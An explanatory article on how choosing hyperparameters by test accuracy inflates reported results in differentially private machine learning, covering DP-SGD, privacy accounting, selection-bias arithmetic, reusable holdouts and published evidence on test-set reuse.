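# Hyperparameter tuning on test data in differentially private machine learning: how it inflates reported accuracy, what private tuning costs, and how common the practice has been

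## Private training, its settings, and what validation and test sets are for

Differentially private machine learning trains models on sensitive records, such as medical images or private messages, while mathematically limiting how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. The training algorithm enforces this limit by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. The size of the reduction depends heavily on a few hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts. Researchers usually choose them by training many times with different values and keeping the ones that score best. If they compare these runs on the same test data they later use to report accuracy, the reported accuracy will be too high. If they leave the search out of the privacy calculation, the privacy guarantee will look stronger than it is.

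### The guarantee

A randomized algorithm $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. Together, ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Deep learning work usually accepts ε up to about 10, according to *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google researchers (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023). The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because in the worst case the algorithm exposes each record outright with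 probability δ, and an attacker would expect to identify δn people.

A "record" is normally one training example, so a person who contributed twenty photographs gets weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. Some papers define "differ in one record" as adding or removing a record, and others as replacing one. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the replacement definition is roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

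### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest as its parameters change), averages the gradients, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version that most of the field still uses, DP-SGD. With parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $N$ training examples, one step goes like this:

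1. Sample a batch by including each example independently with probability $q = B/N$, where $B$ is the batch size.
2. Compute each example's gradient $g_i$ and clip it to length at most $C$: $\;\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C)$.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by the batch size: $\;\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$.
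4. Update the parameters: $\;\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde g_t$.

Clipping ensures that one record shifts the sum of gradients by at most $C$, a shift that noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ can mask. Without clipping, a single unusual example could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its presence.

Each step leaks a little, and a piece of software called a privacy accountant totals the leakage over all $T$ steps. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of ε, it is enough to choose

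$$\sigma \;\ge\; c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $c$. In their worked example, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps cost ε ≈ 1.26 and 40,000 steps cost ε ≈ 2.55, so four times the training costs about twice the ε. The best general-purpose theorem available before their work gave 9.34 and 24.22 for exactly the same two training runs. A reported ε therefore depends on the accountant as well as on the training, which is why Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, want papers to name the accountant they used.

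### The settings and how they interact

| Setting | What it controls | Effect on ε | What goes wrong at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | Length of each step | None | Too low, and the model is still half-trained when the steps run out; too high, and accuracy collapses |
| Clipping norm C | Longest gradient one example may have | None | Too low, and the average can point the wrong way; too high, and the noise σC swamps the gradients |
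| Noise multiplier σ | Noise as a multiple of C | Higher σ lowers ε | Too low, and ε is large; too high, and little signal survives |
| Batch size B | Examples per step, and so the sampling rate q | Higher B raises ε | Too low, and noise dominates the average; too high, and each step becomes expensive |
| Number of steps T | Length of training | Higher T raises ε | Too low, and the model underfits; too high, and every step needs more noise |

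Researchers usually start from a target such as ε = 3, pick a batch size and a number of steps, and use the accountant to calculate the noise multiplier that will use up the budget exactly at the last step. At a fixed ε, σ therefore follows from q and T, so in practice researchers don't search over all five settings independently. Training for longer allows more steps but requires more noise in each one.

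Batch size involves a similar trade-off. The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B, so a bigger batch reduces it. Ponomareva and colleagues show that, at a constant number of steps, a batch K times larger cuts this noise by nearly a factor of K until B reaches roughly $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$. Beyond that point, σ has to rise almost as fast as B, so larger batches barely reduce the noise further. Keeping the number of steps constant with bigger batches also takes more computation. If the computing budget allows only a fixed number of passes over the data (epochs), doubling the batch halves the number of steps.

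The learning rate η and the clipping norm C are more tightly linked. If every gradient in the batch is longer than C, clipping shortens each to length C. The noise is also proportional to C, so the update is ηC times a quantity that depends on neither, and halving C while doubling η leaves it unchanged. Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce a grid of image-classification results in which accuracy stays high along the diagonal where ηC is constant. Once C exceeds the typical gradient length, clipping does nothing but the noise keeps growing, and accuracy drops to zero. A learning rate that is right for one clipping norm can therefore be badly wrong for another, and tuning them one at a time can miss the combinations that work well.

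### Why private training needs a search

The most systematic measurement of how these settings affect accuracy comes from Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe (2024), whose replication study *R+R* tested the field's common beliefs about them. They trained models with 3,822 randomly drawn combinations of learning rate, clipping norm, batch size and number of epochs, across six image and text datasets, six network architectures and ε between 3 and 7.5. They then fitted a regression model to predict test accuracy from the settings, and divided the variance in its predictions among them. The learning rate alone explained 23–28% of that variance and the clipping norm alone 23–24%. Their interaction explained another 10–13%, bringing the total to about 60%. Batch size and number of epochs each explained under 3%.

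When results were averaged over everything else, learning rates between 0.5 and 1 did best, as did clipping norms in the same range, but setting both in that range at once gave poor accuracy. On images, the good combinations lay along a curve where the product of learning rate and clipping norm, ηC, is constant, as expected from the algebra. The pattern was weaker on text. Morsbach and colleagues conclude that practitioners cannot entirely avoid tuning.

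Morsbach and colleagues' finding that batch size hardly matters is harder to reconcile with other work. Abadi and colleagues saw a relatively large effect on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the best batch size near the square root of N, though they varied one setting at a time. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, also found that batch size matters when they privately fine-tuned pretrained models for a small fixed number of epochs. The disagreement is probably due in part to the ranges tested. Morsbach and colleagues varied the learning rate and clipping norm from 0.00001 to 10, so much of their variance must come from runs that failed outright, and the difference between a good batch size and a mediocre one looks tiny compared with the effect of a failed run.

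Many researchers use a default for the clipping norm C, often 1 or 0.1, instead of tuning it. Rehn and colleagues found that no single clipping norm or batch size was best across privacy levels and models. Tighter privacy required a larger clipping norm, although theory had suggested a smaller one. Their explanation is that heavier noise leaves more examples unlearned, and because those examples have large gradients, a small C removes most of their signal. They also tried automatic clipping, which removes C as a setting. It performed roughly as well as a tuned clipping norm on easy problems but clearly worse on hard ones, especially at small ε. A default is therefore a reasonable choice for a problem much like the one it came from.

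Settings from non-private training are also a doubtful substitute. Demelius and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that tuning directly on private models can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness across groups than reusing non-private settings, but stressed that any tuning leaks additional information. Design choices beyond the five settings add to the search. Mokhtari and colleagues report that an earlier team raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 50.8% to 79.7% by combining larger batches, different normalization, repeated augmentation of each image and parameter averaging. The same techniques gave mixed results on two medical datasets.

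Searching for good hyperparameters takes substantial work, but it improves results. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) describes the usual method as repeating the training procedure many times with different settings and selecting the best.

### Three rules for adding up privacy

Any account of what such a search costs rests on three properties of differential privacy.

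Under basic composition, if algorithms with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁), …, (ε_k, δ_k) run on the same dataset, their combined outputs satisfy (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differential privacy. Fifty training runs at ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 50. Privacy accountants give smaller totals because they track leakage in more detail than a single (ε, δ) pair does, but the total still grows with every run. Abadi and colleagues noted in 2016 that one could add up the privacy losses of all the settings tried, but that it should be possible to do better because only the most accurate model matters.

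Anything computed from a private output without going back to the data keeps the same guarantee, a property called **post-processing**. A hospital can therefore publish a privately trained model and let strangers query it without limit. The property is easy to over-apply. It covers comparing fifty private models by their accuracy on public images, but if the models are compared by their accuracy on held-out patients, it does not cover those patients, because the comparison uses their records.

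**Parallel composition** applies when algorithms run on parts of a dataset that share no records. The combined guarantee is (max εᵢ, max δᵢ), since each record enters only one computation. Suppose a researcher trains a model at ε = 2 on 45,000 records, then releases its accuracy on 5,000 other records, with enough noise to make that release private at ε = 1. The model and the accuracy together satisfy ε = 2. If the researcher had measured accuracy on the training records instead, the total would have been ε = 3.

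### Training, validation and test data

The standard practice in machine learning is to split the data into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. Researchers compare settings on the validation set, which is kept out of training. The test set is kept out of both steps and used once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples.

The test set must not be used to compare settings, because the highest score tends to be partly due to luck. Private training adds more random variation, since every run draws fresh noise. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, warn that readers may mistake a single lucky run for a new state of the art.

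Many benchmarks have no validation set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and MNIST has 60,000 and 10,000. Anyone who wants a validation set has to take it from the training images. In private training, this leaves the model fewer examples to learn from, and each remaining example takes more noise to hide because it makes up a larger share of the data. Going from 50,000 to 45,000 training images at the same batch size raises the sampling rate q by 11%, and by the formula above the noise multiplier may have to rise by about as much. A researcher can choose settings on the split and then retrain on all 50,000 images, but this requires one more private run.

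Rehn and colleagues merged any existing validation split into the training data and evaluated on the test set. This does little harm for their purpose, which was to measure how accuracy varies with the clipping norm, but the best score found this way is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on new data.

### Two separate faults

Test-set tuning means choosing settings, checkpoints or runs by their accuracy on the test set and then reporting accuracy on the same set, which biases the reported figure upwards. Unaccounted tuning means searching over settings on private data and leaving the privacy loss from the search out of the reported ε, which makes ε too small whichever held-out set the researcher used for the comparison. People often confuse the two because both happen during tuning.

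Suppose a researcher trains 100 models on CIFAR-10, each at ε = 3. If she picks the one with the best test accuracy and reports that accuracy with ε = 3, she commits both faults, since the accuracy is inflated and the ε covers only one of the 100 runs. If she picks by accuracy on 5,000 held-out training images and uses the test set once, the accuracy is sound but the ε still covers only one run. If she picks on the test images but reports an ε that covers all 100 runs and the choice among them, the privacy claim holds but the accuracy is inflated. If she finds her settings on a different, public dataset, then trains once on CIFAR-10 and tests once, she commits neither fault.

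CIFAR-10's images have been public for years, so training on them puts nobody's privacy at risk. The ε in a paper that uses them is a claim about what the method would guarantee on sensitive data. A hospital that copied the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search, would get a weaker guarantee than the ε reported in the paper's abstract. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore ask authors to state which "data touches" their guarantee covers. They want at least a guarantee for the final training run, and ideally a second, weaker one that includes the tuning.

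## How choosing settings by test accuracy raises the reported score

Test-set tuning inflates reported accuracy because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if each score is unbiased on its own.

### The bias

Suppose a researcher trains one private model with each of $k$ settings and measures all of them on the test set. The observed accuracy of setting $i$ is

$$A_i = \mu_i + e_i ,$$

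where $\mu_i$ is the accuracy the setting would average over many training runs and unlimited new data, and $e_i$ is the luck in this one measurement. For a single setting fixed in advance, $e_i$ averages zero, so $A_i$ is a fair estimate. The trouble starts when the researcher picks the setting $\hat\imath$ with the highest score. The highest score is at least as large as $A_j$ for every setting $j$, so its expected value is at least $\mu_j$ for every $j$. Therefore

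$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\hat\imath}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i A_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat\imath}] .$$

The left-hand side is the average reported score. The right-hand side is what the same procedure would score on average on fresh data with fresh training noise. The difference between them is the inflation, which equals the winning setting's average luck, $\mathbb{E}[e_{\hat\imath}]$. The middle term shows that the reported score is too high on average even for the best setting in the search, which the researcher may not have picked.

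Tuning also produces a real gain in accuracy. Suppose the default setting scores 60%, and a paper reports 68.6% for a tuned setting that would average 66.5% on fresh data. Of the 8.6-point gain, 6.5 points are real and 2.1 are inflation. A researcher who tuned on a validation set instead would keep the real gain and avoid the inflation.

Inflation is largest when the settings are equally good, because the selected setting is then always the one whose test accuracy was raised most by chance. If one setting is better than the rest by much more than the noise, it is selected regardless of chance, and the inflation is close to zero. Private searches often include many combinations that fail outright, which increase $k$, the number of settings tried, without adding to the inflation.

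Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 non-private models to measure the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They paired eight models with each of five benchmarks and ran 30 searches per pair, each over 30 random configurations. For every search, they chose the best configuration once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same configuration in almost half of the searches, so choosing by test accuracy gained nothing in those searches.

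### Test-set luck and training luck

The luck $e_i$ has two sources, which need different remedies:

$$A_i = \mu_i + b_i + r_i .$$

Test-set luck, $b_i$, is how much higher setting $i$ scores on these test images than on new ones, averaged over many training runs. It arises because the test set is finite. Training luck, $r_i$, is how far this one run scored above the setting's average on the same test images. It comes from the random initial weights, the random batches and, in DP-SGD, the noise added at every step.

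The chance make-up of a test set affects all settings mostly alike. If it happens to contain many easy images, every setting scores higher and their order stays the same. Choosing the best-scoring setting inflates the reported score only to the extent that chance affects settings differently, and these differences are often small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. Among 20 randomly picked CIFAR-10 models from an automated architecture search, the figure was 97.5%.

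If two equally accurate models agree in this sense on a share $\eta$ of images, the difference between their scores on $n$ test images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\eta)/n}$. With 10,000 images, that is 0.39 points at 85% agreement and 0.16 points at 97.5%.

Training luck varies from run to run, so researchers can remove it by retraining the winning setting several times with new seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator). They then report the average of the new runs, leaving out the run that won. Test-set luck remains because the new runs are all tested on the same images, and only new test data can remove it.

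A run that scores above average on a test set may or may not be more accurate on new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same non-private CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and split the test images into two halves. After 64 epochs, accuracy on the full test set varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage came almost entirely from which images were in the first half. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that it would be 0.52 points on unlimited new data, so the short runs that scored best were in fact better models.

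Jordan's method of separating the two cases also works for private training. If a run's mistakes on different images were independent of each other, its test accuracy would vary between runs with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. Any variance beyond this reflects real differences between the trained models. For a model with 66.5% accuracy and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.47 points. In repeated private runs of one CIFAR-10 setting at ε = 8, Bao and Bindschaedler measured 0.93 points. Subtracting the variances leaves at least 0.80 points of real variation, so about three quarters of the variance comes from some private models being better than others.

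A lucky private model would therefore probably stay above average on new images. Its score is still a poor estimate of the method's accuracy, because anyone else who uses the method has to draw new noise. They can't reuse the lucky seed. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that the seed determines the noise that protects the records, so fixing it, or choosing it by a rule an attacker could repeat, breaks the privacy guarantee.

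### Example: fifty equally good settings

Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that all have a true average of 66.5%, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected largest of 50 draws is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

$$66.5 + 2.25 \times 0.93 \approx 68.6\% .$$

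The researcher reports an accuracy 2.1 points too high, and the search has not improved the model, because all 50 settings are equally good. The table below gives the same calculation for other numbers of settings. Its last column uses a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the value Jordan found for long non-private training.

| Settings tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Inflation at 0.93 points | Inflation at 0.15 points |
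|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of settings $k$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ for large $k$. Trying five settings produces half as much inflation as trying fifty, so even a small search can noticeably raise the reported score if the runs are noisy.

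The normal curve slightly overestimates the gain here. The best of Bao and Bindschaedler's 500 actual runs scored 68.61%, about what the formula predicts for the best of 50, so the true gain for 50 draws from their runs must be a little under 2.1 points.

Averaging several runs before choosing reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. If the researcher trains every setting five times and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls to 0.42 points and the inflation to 0.9 points, but this takes five times as much computation. Retraining only the chosen setting with new seeds takes much less computation and, in this example, removes the bias completely, as the new runs average 66.5%.

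### Example: a worst-case bound for a hundred settings

Statistical theory also limits how far test accuracy can stray from true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality says that a model trained without the test set has a probability of at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 n}$ of scoring more than $\tau$ away from its true accuracy on $n$ test examples. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of $k$ such models:

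$$\Pr[\text{some model is off by more than } \tau] \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\tau^2 n} .$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for τ. With 100 settings fixed in advance and 10,000 test images,

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 100/0.05)}{2\cdot 10{,}000}} \approx 0.020 ,$$

or about 2 points. The number of settings has little effect, since the bound is 1.4 points for a single model and 2.5 points for 10,000 models. The size of the test set matters far more. With 1,000 test images instead of 10,000, the bound for 100 settings rises to 6.4 points.

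Both examples give about 2 points by coincidence. The 2.1 points are the expected inflation from training luck. The bound is a worst-case limit on the gap between a trained model's test score and the same model's accuracy on unlimited new data. It doesn't count a run's luck as error if that luck carries over to new images.

The worst-case estimate of test-set luck is also very pessimistic because it doesn't account for similarity between models. With ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 models can all score within 1 point of their true accuracies. Mania and colleagues showed that accounting for the measured similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million assuming that all models classify the easy images correctly and err independently on the rest. Choosing the best of fifty equally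 good models with 85% agreement would add only about 0.6 points from test-set luck on 10,000 images, according to the formula for the difference between two scores.

### Why adaptive search can do worse

The bound holds only if the models don't depend on the test set. A fixed grid and random search both meet this condition. But many researchers look at the first test scores, narrow the grid around the best settings and train again. The later models then depend on the test set, so the bound no longer applies.

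Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that shows how bad this can get. Take a test set with yes-or-no labels that the attacker can't see:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and look at their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each example, submit the majority vote of the lists that are left.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance on this test set, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 lists, the best single list should score about 51.6% and the majority vote about 57%, but the vote would be right only half the time on new data. In general, with $n$ labels and $k$ models, the error in measured accuracy grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the models are fixed in advance, but like $\sqrt{k/n}$ under this attack.

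Nobody tunes a neural network this way, but ordinary tuning can also combine small gains that are due to chance. A researcher might keep a clipping norm because it scored 0.2 points higher on the test set, then choose a batch size and a type of data augmentation for the same reason. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse.

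Their remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what the researcher learns from the held-out data. The researcher submits a model, and the algorithm compares its average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm returns an answer with random noise added. Because most answers reveal so little, the number of questions can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits to the training data is at most quadratic in that size.

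Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm does a similar job for competition leaderboards. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, only a limited number of such improvements are possible, so the participant learns little about the hidden labels. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the resulting error scales as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions, even if each one depends on all the earlier scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the official one.

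### How private access to held-out data limits the bias

Thresholdout gets its guarantee from differential privacy. To overfit to a test set, a procedure has to respond to the accidents of particular test examples, and differential privacy limits how much its output can respond to any one of them. Dwork and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the choice of a model is ε-differentially private with respect to $n$ held-out examples, with δ = 0, then

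$$\Pr[\text{held-out accuracy exceeds true accuracy by } \varepsilon \text{ or more}] \;\le\; 3e^{-\varepsilon^2 n} .$$

With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, the probability of a gap of 2 points or more is at most 5.5%. By basic composition, the guarantee also holds for adaptive search, where ε is the total over all steps.

The theorem is of limited use in private training because an ε of 0.02 is far stricter than the usual budgets in deep learning, and at ε = 1 the bound only rules out a gap of 100 points. Noise in the comparison will still tend to reduce overfitting at ordinary budgets, but the theorem doesn't quantify the reduction.

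Differential privacy limits overfitting to the test set only if it covers the test examples. DP-SGD's noise protects only the training examples, so a researcher who reads the exact test scores of 100 privately trained models can still overfit.

### Unequal tuning

Most papers report accuracy to show that a new method beats an older one. If both methods are equally good and equally noisy, and the researcher tries the same number of settings for each on the test set, the inflation cancels on average. But if the researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and runs the baseline only once, the new method leads by 2.1 points on average with the numbers from the first example. If the baseline gets five tries, the expected lead is still 1 point.

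Fregonara and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When they chose one model's configuration on the test set and its competitors' on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When they chose every configuration on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, but the top model stayed the same. They conclude that comparing test-tuned models with each other is reasonable, provided that researchers disclose the tuning.

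Giving each method the same number of tries may not make a comparison fair in private training, because some methods can be noisier than others. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy, but single runs vary by 1.2 points for one and 0.6 points for the other. After 50 tries each, the noisier method's best test score will be about 1.3 points higher on average.

Unequal tuning can also give a new method a lead that comes from a longer search and not from the method. This isn't inflation in the strict sense, because the longer search finds settings that really are better, and part of the lead will hold up on new data and with new seeds. Researchers can't detect the problem with a clean test set, so they have to give the baseline the same search. While reproducing other people's methods, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a new record for private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, 97.34%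 at ε = 1, with ordinary clipping, a powerful pretrained model and some tuning. They don't regard it as a meaningful improvement.

### Evidence that reusing test sets does little harm

Despite the theory, large studies of non-private models have found surprisingly little overfitting to test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models scored 3–15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. Years of tuning on the old images does not seem to have caused the drop. If it had, the newest models should have gained less and less on the new images, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, with no diminishing returns.

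Accuracy probably dropped because the new images are somewhat harder. *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, a 2021 paper on estimating this kind of overfitting, notes as further evidence that the drop was about as large for models designed before ImageNet existed, which nobody could have tuned on its test set.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points, and these averages centred on zero. In the most popular competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the gaps were about 1 point at most,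 even among the top tenth of submissions. The five clear exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Several mechanisms could explain why the worst case doesn't occur. Mania and colleagues found that models make similar mistakes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that having many classes makes overfitting harder. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

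Tuning on the test set may still raise every model's score by roughly the same amount, a possibility that Recht and colleagues say they can't exclude. Fregonara and colleagues later measured such a shift by deliberately choosing configurations on the test set. Depending on the model, this raised accuracy by 0.1–0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7–1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small synthetic benchmark. On three small language tasks, the increase ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. They used random search over only 30 configurations, and they warn that adaptive methods could produce larger gaps.

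### Does the reassurance carry over to private training?

The findings from studies of new test sets and Kaggle competitions apply only partly to private training. Those studies scored existing models on new data without retraining them, so they could detect test-set luck but not the part of training luck that makes one model really better than another. This hardly matters for long non-private training, where that part is tiny, but in private training it appears to be the larger part of training luck. If someone tested a lucky private model on newly collected CIFAR-10 images, the model would probably keep most of its lead, and the test would reveal little wrong with a score 2 points above what the method usually achieves.

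The evidence is more relevant to test-set luck alone, because private researchers use the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as everyone else and can do fewer runs. Their scores still leave somewhat more room for error, because less accurate models have noisier scores. The standard error on 10,000 images is 0.47 points at 66.5% accuracy and 0.22 points at 95%. Mania and colleagues measured agreement only between non-private models, and private models may well agree less because each run adds its own heavy noise.

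The evidence is weakest for the small, sensitive datasets that private training is meant for. The largest inflation in Fregonara and colleagues' study, 2.8 points, occurred on a language task with only 2,767 examples for training, validation and testing combined. One of the exceptions among the Kaggle competitions had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so Roelofs and colleagues treat its test set as effectively very small. Medical datasets often contain many images per patient, so a hospital that tunes a private model on such a test set may have far fewer independent examples than images.

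## How large the inflation has been in experiments

No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of test-set tuning in private training directly, by running one DP-SGD hyperparameter search and selecting the best run first by validation accuracy and then by test accuracy. The best available evidence comes from two related studies. One compared ways of choosing a classifier trained on private synthetic images, and found that scores fell by 1 to 4 points on average when the choice no longer depended on the test set. The other repeated identical private training runs 500 times. The best run beat the average by 2 to 3 points for models trained from scratch, but by less than half a point for fine-tuned pretrained models.

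### Choosing a classifier for synthetic images

Some private methods release synthetic images instead of a model. The images come from a generator trained on sensitive photographs under differential privacy. To grade them, researchers usually train an ordinary classifier on them and measure its accuracy on real test images. In *DPImageBench*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) graded twelve such methods on seven datasets, generating 60,000 synthetic images each time.

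The classifier changes with every pass over the synthetic images, so researchers have to decide which version, or checkpoint, to score. Gong and colleagues distinguish four protocols:

1. Fixed epoch: train for a preset number of epochs and score the result. This involves no selection and so no bias, but the right number of epochs depends on the data, and a preset one may be too low or too high.
2. Test set as validation: score the checkpoints on the real test images and report the highest accuracy.
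3. Synthetic images as validation: choose the checkpoint that does best on synthetic images, then score it on the real test images. By post-processing, this choice costs no extra privacy.
4. Separate real validation set with noise: hold out real images that neither the generator nor the final test uses. Count how many of them each checkpoint classifies correctly, add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε to each count, and choose the checkpoint with the highest noisy count.

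The noise in the fourth protocol makes the choice private at ε, because one validation image can change each count by at most 1. The generator's training images and the validation images don't overlap, so parallel composition applies and the total privacy loss stays at ε.

Gong and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell under the third and fourth protocols relative to the second. With synthetic validation images, it fell by 4.48 points on average at ε = 1 and by 3.00 points at ε = 10. With the noisy real validation set, it fell by 1.33 and 1.12 points, respectively. They conclude that the common practice of choosing by test accuracy overestimates how useful synthetic images are.

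The averages conceal large differences between individual results, as these examples at ε = 1 show:

| Method and dataset | Best test score | Chosen on synthetic images | Chosen on noisy real validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivImage, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| PDP-Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| PrivImage, Camelyon (tissue slides) | 85.8% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| DP-MERF, CelebA (faces) | 77.8% | 77.4% | 81.0% |
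| DP-Kernel, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 48.2% | 27.0% | 50.2% |
| DP-LoRA, MNIST | 76.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |

The largest drop in accuracy with the noisy validation set was 10 points, for DP-LDM on MNIST. But DP-LoRA, which privately fine-tunes a small part of a pretrained generator, gained 5.6 points on the same dataset.

### Why these differences are not pure selection bias

Write a classifier's test accuracy as $A_c = m_c + e_c$, where $m_c$ is its accuracy on unlimited new images and $e_c$ is its luck on this test set. If $c^*$ is the checkpoint with the best test score and $c'$ is the one chosen some other way, then

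$$A_{c^*}-A_{c'} \;=\; e_{c^*} \;+\; (m_{c^*}-m_{c'}) \;-\; e_{c'} .$$

The first term is the inflation. The middle term is the real difference in quality between the two classifiers, and it can be much larger than the inflation. The last term averages zero because the test images were not used to choose $c'$.

When the validation images are synthetic, most of the gap probably arises because this protocol often picks a classifier that really is worse. A checkpoint can classify synthetic digits very well and still misclassify real ones. DP-LoRA's fall of 50.8 points on MNIST is too large to be luck on a test set of 10,000 images, and that one result contributes more than half a point to the 4.48-point average. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that validating on synthetic images may underestimate how useful a method's output is, and they attribute the smaller gap at ε = 10 to better synthetic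 images.

The noisy real validation set gives a fairer comparison. Its privacy noise matters very little. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4 images, or 0.03 percentage points on the 5,000 validation images of CIFAR-10. The largest of 200 such draws would typically be about 5 images, or 0.1 points. Sampling error is much larger, at about 0.6 points for a classifier with 75% accuracy.

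Run-to-run variation is a more serious problem. In 18 of the 91 pairs of scores at ε = 1 (twelve methods, one of them in two versions, on seven datasets), selecting on the noisy validation set gave a higher test score than selecting on the test set. This could not happen if both protocols had chosen among the same checkpoints, because selecting on the test set picks the checkpoint with the highest test score. Gong and colleagues therefore probably trained new classifiers for each protocol, and each difference would then include random variation between two training runs. That variation should mostly cancel in an average over 91 pairs, but it makes any single pair hard to interpret.

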